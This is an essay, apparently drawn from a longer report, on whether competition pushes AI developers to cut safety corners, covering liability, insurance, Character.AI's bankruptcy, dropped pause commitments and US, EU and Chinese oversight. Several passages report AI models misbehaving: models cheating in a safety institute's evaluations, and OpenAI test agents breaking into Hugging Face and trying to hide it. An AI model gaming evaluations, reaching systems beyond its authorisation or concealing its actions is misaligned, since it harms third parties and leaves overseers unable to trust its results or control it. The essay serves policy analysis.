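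Insurance gives an AI developer a reason to be careful only if the insurer can tell careful developers from fast ones and charge the careful ones less. The insurer must also be willing to cover the loss. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but together these cover roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount.

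The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a different remedy, punitive damages for near misses. Courts would award more than the victim's actual loss, based on the catastrophe that could have happened. Suppose going fast also brings a 20% chance of a small accident that the lone developer survives. Damages of more than 17.5 for each such accident would make the developer careful. For it to bear the full 100 that outsiders expect to lose, damages would have to be 500, which is again more than it could pay.

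This approach would require US courts to change how they award punitive damages. They normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. The approach also depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophe, and some catastrophes may happen without them.

### When safety wins customers

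Customers, as well as lawsuits, can make a developer careful. A bank that lets an AI agent manage customer accounts pays for the agent's mistakes, so it should prefer a reliable model and be willing to pay more for it. A developer with a bad reputation should lose business. If that effect is strong enough, competition becomes a *race to the top*, in which safer developers win customers, staff or trust, and rivals raise their standards in response.

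*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this could work. One provider rents its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every agency, and then negotiates a fee with each one. The agencies add their own safety training and then compete for customers.

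An agency that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. The contest for the prize in Gan's model works in much the same way, except that developers win it through speed. With two agencies whose services are moderately similar, and accidents that halve whenever safety training doubles, Tsoy's formulas give about 15% more training per agency than the level that maximises total profit. With five agencies, they give 53% more.

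This comparison is with what suits the industry, which is a low standard. More competition also leaves each agency with less profit to protect. In the same example, with five agencies instead of two, each agency's chatbot gets about 17% less safety training, unless the provider makes up the difference.

The provider has weaker incentives. In Tsoy's main model, it bears none of the accident costs, so it gains from safety only through higher fees. Each negotiation gives it only part of the value its safety work creates. In one case, agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider captures half the value, and its general training carries over only partly to each agency's tasks (a transfer parameter of one half). If the agencies also do their own training, the provider does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay for more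 if they could act together, but each bargains separately.

Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's safety training changes. Adding new liability on top of what the agencies already bear increases safety training if the accidents are mostly preventable. If they aren't, it mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety training can fall.

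In this model, adding rival providers lowers fees without changing the amount of safety training, as long as switching between providers is costly. This result differs sharply from those of the race models because nobody in Tsoy's market gains anything by arriving first. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk, and assumes that agencies bear the full cost of their accidents and that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful. The results are therefore a decent guide to bad advice from chatbots, but are of very little use for understanding the lone developer's 1,000.

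### Buyers can reward only what they can observe

Tsoy's agencies also know how safe the model is when they negotiate the fee. Real buyers often don't know this and have to rely on the developer's account, run expensive tests themselves, or trust scores that someone else publishes.

Buyers who choose the model with the highest published score may even be paying for one that cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. It warns that a model can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its surroundings. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

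Even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Buyers care if a model cheats because cheating spoils the work they paid for. They have much less at stake in what a developer's unreleased models do to other companies during testing, and they usually can't see it anyway. Concern for reputation might give developers some of the missing incentive, though investors at least seem forgiving. Anthropic's record stock-market debut came after it had disclosed that its models had accessed outside systems without authorisation.

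### What the courts are being asked to do

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns this kind of harm to strangers. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is close to an economist's definition of an external cost.

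The complaint also alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. If this is true, it is consistent with the market argument, because customers use the released products but never see the training and experiments. The practice may also have an innocent explanation, since a developer may need to test a model without its safeguards to measure how dangerous it is. Testing that way makes it more important to contain the model, and the state says OpenAI knew its containment was weak.

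California argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that endanger the community at large, and that the company's safety promises were deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

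The demand for profits avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays while it is still solvent, and nobody has to put a price on a catastrophe. If a court took back the lone developer's extra 15 whenever its gamble succeeded, the value of going fast would fall to 90, below the 100 from being careful. But it is hard to prove which profits came from the risk, especially when the models involved were not yet on sale.

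At least eight states have sued OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged harm to users. Florida's suit, filed in June, seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and names chief executive Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land (2026). Even at the maximum penalty, a court would have to find 100,000 violations for the total to reach $1 billion, about a week of OpenAI's sales. Suing an executive can recover personal wealth even if the company collapses, but neither the company nor any individual could pay for a catastrophe.

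### Character.AI's creditors

Inability to pay is already a practical problem for smaller companies. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app popular with teenagers, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after several families had sued it over children's suicides and self-harm, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

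In early December an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), calls this "a successful outcome for all of our stakeholders". Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two bids will bring in about $44.7 million, less than the company's debt when it filed for bankruptcy. As of August, the company had been losing $8–9 million a month. People suing over an injury are usually ordinary creditors, who generally get nothing until the costs of running the bankruptcy have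 been paid.

The families can't simply pursue the buyer for the rest, because the company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the app will continue under a new owner that doesn't owe the old company's victims, who will have to share whatever money the sale leaves behind. State attorneys general have told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hearing to approve the sales is on 7 and 8 December.

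Character.AI would probably have run out of money even without the lawsuits. The company said that legal costs contributed to its failure, but it spent about $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays these figures from 404 Media's reporting on court filings. Liability works worst when a company is running out of money, because the company has less and less to lose from the next lawsuit.

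### Insurers are backing away

Insurers could in theory put pressure on developers in some ways that courts can't, by inspecting them and charging the careless ones more. So far, some insurers are moving to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from policies protecting company directors and professionals.

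These exclusions apply to businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. Losing cover may increase a large business's demand for safe models, because it now pays for accidents itself. A small business may be unable to pay damages, leaving its victims uncompensated. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to find out which models are dangerous. Specialist policies might eventually do better, but insurers need a record of past claims to set a sensible price, and no such record exists for a catastrophe. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could cause losses greater than the whole insurance industry could cover.

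### Which harms liability can reach

Liability works best when a victim can show which model caused the harm and the company responsible can afford to pay. Both are often true of dangerous medical advice and break-ins at other companies, and a company with OpenAI's sales can pay for a great many of them. It should be possible to make large developers pay for most of the damage from such harms, though proving what caused a suicide, for example, can be very difficult.

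Liability does much less about harm that is spread thinly or hard to trace. Someone who loses savings to an AI-written scam will rarely know which model wrote it, and even if they do, the developer can blame the scammer. Lawsuits are also slow. California sued within four months of the break-in, but big cases commonly take years, and the takeoff period in Gan's main scenario lasts 18 months. A fine imposed after the race is over can influence a developer only if the developer expected it.

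Liability mostly cannot make developers pay for a catastrophe. A developer's market value consists largely of expected future profits, which would collapse along with the company's prospects just as victims filed their claims. After extinction, there would be no claimants and no court. Liability can still lower these risks indirectly, by making developers pay for near misses and give up the profits of risky conduct while they are solvent. For the risks that remain, someone has to stop the developer before it takes them.

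## Do AI companies cut safety when rivals press them?

The race models predict that developers will take more risk under pressure. Researchers have tested this on paid volunteers, and the companies' safety policies show which promises developers made and dropped as competition grew.

### Volunteers in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. They analysed data from 338 participants, 44% of them South African. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. At the end, the player furthest ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

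Each Unsafe move increased a winner's risk of losing everything, while losers did not face this risk. A winner who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect only 5.4. If these are the only two strategies, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both this group and the 60% group, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, where two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

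Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The findings in the paper's title and summary come from a later search for other patterns. They are weaker evidence because anyone who checks enough possible patterns will find some by chance.

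The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. With that analysis, the figure drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

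The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which only one player had chosen Unsafe, that player was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if ahead. These results give rather weak support to the title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development.

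Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't tell us whether people would have played more safely without one. Running the same game with a single player, or with a prize that both players share, would test this. (Han received funding for research on this subject from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation.)

*Humans Are More Diverse*, which both researchers also worked on, put language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. The choices also depended on how the game was presented. One small model never chose Unsafe when the game was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time when the same rules were given a different story. That model could recall the rules almost perfectly, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the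 state of the race only 22% of the time. In games with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. I expect these results reflect the prompts more than the effects of racing.

The human experiment is a better guide, but still a rough one. The volunteers had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake, and their unsafe choices could not hurt outsiders. A company has months to decide, and its lawyers, regulators and staff may object. Still, ordinary volunteers took the risks more than half the time, which makes it harder to argue that only unusually reckless people would do so.

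### Anthropic's promise to pause

A *pause commitment* is a developer's promise to stop training or release if a model reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2023) made one in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for a given level of danger. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

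Anthropic loosened parts of the policy over the next two years, as the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows. In October 2024 the company allowed six months of improvements to a model between full rounds of testing, up from three, because the shorter interval had made teams test more often but less well. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next danger level before building models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring security at that level to protect against sophisticated insiders.

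Anthropic gave plausible technical reasons for these changes, though each change also made the policy easier to keep. The October 2024 version also had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. But Anthropic still made its central promise in May 2025, writing that if a model in training became too capable for the security in place, "we will pause training until we have implemented" the right standard.

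Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on where its competitors stand.

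| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
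| A close race in which some competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't include the last row, which covers what the other three leave out. This is also the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover, but this is much weaker than a commitment.

The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the acceleration test requires overall progress to speed up. The test would not be met if AI tools were doing a huge amount of the work but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress were declining.

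### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change.

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either.
- **Governments had moved slowly**, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
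- **One company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards.** Anthropic cited a report from RAND that calls the highest level of security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, "currently not possible".

Anthropic's representatives were more direct about competition in comments to the press. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

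I think competition was probably the main cause of this particular change. Ambiguous tests explain why Anthropic wanted to replace fixed thresholds, but not why its promise to delay should depend on rivals. Safeguards that are impossible to build don't explain that either, since under the old policy they were a reason to pause. They became a reason to drop the promise because Anthropic expected others to keep going.

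Anthropic was responding to competition it expected, though. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones push ahead, "has not yet arisen". Acting on that expectation fits the race models, in which a developer's beliefs about its rivals are enough to keep it racing. But a company that found its promise too burdensome could give the same explanation, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

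In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers blaming competitive pressure an oversimplification but not a mistake, and reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

The rewrite did add a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review it. Later versions gave the power to approve those reviewers to the trust that helps oversee the company. These additions make it easier for outsiders to see dangers, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop when it finds one.

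### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month called for stopping development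 of a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. The index lists this among the pledges that companies have since weakened or dropped, but it is much less clear that competition was Meta's reason.

A clause like OpenAI's has no effect until a rival releases a system carelessly. But if every developer has such a clause, one careless release allows all of them to relax their safeguards. The volunteers who copied their rivals' Unsafe moves behaved similarly.

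Companies can copy good practices too. Anthropic says it hoped its first safety policy would start a race to the top, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So competition, or at least imitation, seems to have first helped spread safety frameworks and later helped weaken them.

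Executives' support for a pause that binds everyone does not replace these promises. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company has committed to pause first, and that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or end it.

### What the safety grades measure

The institute publishes its index twice a year. Its staff collect public documents, test results, news reports and survey answers, and outside experts then grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers took part, though not all graded every area. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades.

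| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

The companies got their lowest grades for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got better than a D+ in July. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the December reviewers had found that no company had a robust strategy for controlling such systems.

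These grades warrant caution. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has publicly warned about losing control of AI, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote one of the race models. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute lists among its own projects. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

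Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt, because customers then choose the safety controls. This is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

Small changes in the grades mean little because the institute changed its method between the two editions. It added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades even if a company's behaviour stayed the same. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies, as in Anthropic's case.

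However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest models and the best safety grades, while companies further behind mostly do worse. Falling behind could make companies cut corners on safety. But richer companies may also be able to afford more safety staff and better documentation, or the leaders may have cared more about safety from the start. Meta's grade rose slightly even though it was behind. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

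### Testing time and resources for safety

What a company does in the weeks before a release matters more than its written promises. In the best-known report of rushed testing, the Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both could be true. Automated tests are faster, but they are less likely to find dangers that nobody thought to test for.

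Frequent releases also make long tests less useful. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and found that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. This is a problem even for a developer that never shortens its tests. Competition probably adds to it by making releases more frequent, although a company without rivals would have some of the same trouble if its technology improved rapidly.

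Safety reports can also be late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing that first release as experimental, and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. The delay is consistent with a rush to match rivals, but it could equally reflect a loose view of what counts as a release.

Evidence that competition reduces the resources for safety work is patchier. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team, which OpenAI had by then dissolved, had never received anything close to that share. Products and other research needed the same chips, so this is good evidence that safety work competes with commercial work inside a company. It is weaker evidence that pressure from rivals is the cause, since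 a monopolist would also be tempted to use its chips for products.

One of the few published figures on staffing comes from Anthropic, which estimated in May 2025 that its third level of security would require about 5–10% of employees to do security-related work. This was a projected need rather than a headcount, and it mostly concerned protecting models from theft. The July index reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. The Future of Life Institute warns that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. Regular figures for safety staff, computing power and days of testing would be more useful than another set of grades.

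### When developers held back

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is the best example of commercial restraint. In early 2026, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, including in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to the model and waited until June to offer the public a successor, Fable 5, with additional safeguards. It presumably gave up much revenue in the meantime.

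The US government caused some other delays that summer. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. These cases show that a government can slow a release, but they are weak evidence of what the companies would have done on their own.

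Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all previously banned military work and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

These examples rule out the simplest version of the claim, that a developer will always choose profit over safety. They are less of a problem for the race models, because Mythos could do things that no earlier model could, and a developer with a lead loses less by waiting. OpenAI's training pauses later in 2026 are harder for the race models to explain, because OpenAI had close competitors at the time, but each pause lasted two weeks or less. A stronger counterexample would be a developer that held back a finished model for months while a rival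 sold one just as good.

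## How much outside oversight do AI developers face?

Frontier developers face some regulation. By late 2026 they had to publish safety policies in California, test their most capable models for serious risks in the European Union, and register public chatbots with the government in China. Ordinary laws on fraud, privacy and defective products also apply to them. "Unregulated" fits the choices in the race models much better, which are how fast to build and how much risk to take. Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to get permission before they train or release a model.

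| Regime | Before training | Before release | After an incident | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (voluntary) | Nothing | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | Nothing | National Security Agency and others | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nothing | Monitor dangerous capabilities, including during training | Fix the problem | An auditor the company hires | None |
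| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Tell the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing specific | Much the same as California | Tell the state within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
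| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission once the model is due to pass a size threshold | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Report without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI rules | Use lawfully obtained data | Pass a security assessment and register | Remove unlawful content and report it | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

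### The federal review of new models

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required developers of very large models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

Its replacement is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, federal agencies design classified tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this section of the order authorises "a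 mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking any rule. The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so the review would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review works. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework behind the review. The groups, which included the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves.

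Officials have also gone further than the order's voluntary terms, as when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. In August, five Senate Democrats complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. So the government can stop a release when it wants to, but developers have little way of knowing what would make it do so. This is a poor substitute for a common rule, because a developer that holds back can't count on officials to restrain its rivals in the same way.

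### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models broke out of tests, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

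1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or *outside evaluator*, an organisation that tests a developer's models or audits its practices, assesses the controls.
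4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The structure resembles how large companies check their accounts, and it could catch much carelessness. An auditor might listen to an engineer whose manager dismissed a warning. But financial auditors work under securities law, with a regulator that can punish them and their clients. The accord has no penalties or enforcer, and the final control is the company's own board.

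The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Developers promise to repair any weak controls their auditors find, but not to stop training in the meantime. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text mentions that laws might eventually follow, but it doesn't commit anyone to them.

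The accord set no deadlines, but the six companies later agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene its board committee. Nobody has set a deadline for finishing the audits.

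The order of these deadlines is a little odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before settling the standards to audit. The company also writes those standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets them even if they are too weak. The six companies have promised to meet regularly to discuss standards, and how much the accord achieves will depend heavily on whether they agree on demanding ones.

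### Congress has not made the checks compulsory

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its defeat is little evidence of how many senators supported it.

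*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate compromise drafted by Senate negotiators. It would have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state AI laws. It would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, which would have been the first real federal power to refuse a release. These talks had also stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

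Other proposals would do less. Warner's earlier Secure AI Act would force developers to give the government access to their most capable models for testing, but developers could release a model without approval and would not have to fix problems the tests found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists a model "evading control" of its developer or user among the dangers it covers. None of these bills had become law when Congress left for the midterm elections.

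### California and New York

The strictest American rules on frontier developers come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

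The duty to follow a published framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal one. But the developer still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a law of this kind would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

California requires AI developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face arguably qualifies, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done. Carson (2026), president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The people building the most powerful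 AI* that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to disclose such incidents. Carson overlooks California's rule, but the complaint mostly stands because developers report to the state in confidence.

The penalties are small for the largest developers. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in roughly every ten minutes at its late-2026 sales rate of about $50 billion a year. A court order or bad publicity would probably worry the company more.

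New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law, which dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a transparency bill for the largest models, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

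The federal government has tried repeatedly to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and not create any new federal body to regulate AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own sectors, such as medicine or banking. If Congress followed these recommendations, no state or federal regulator would be responsible for overseeing how developers train frontier models.

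The House draft behind the FRONTIER Act included a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the Washington Examiner lists the Illinois bill among those the draft would not override. The exact wording will matter a lot, because an override could remove every state rule on training and still leave state laws on chatbots in place.

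### Europe and China

The EU AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. They must all document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

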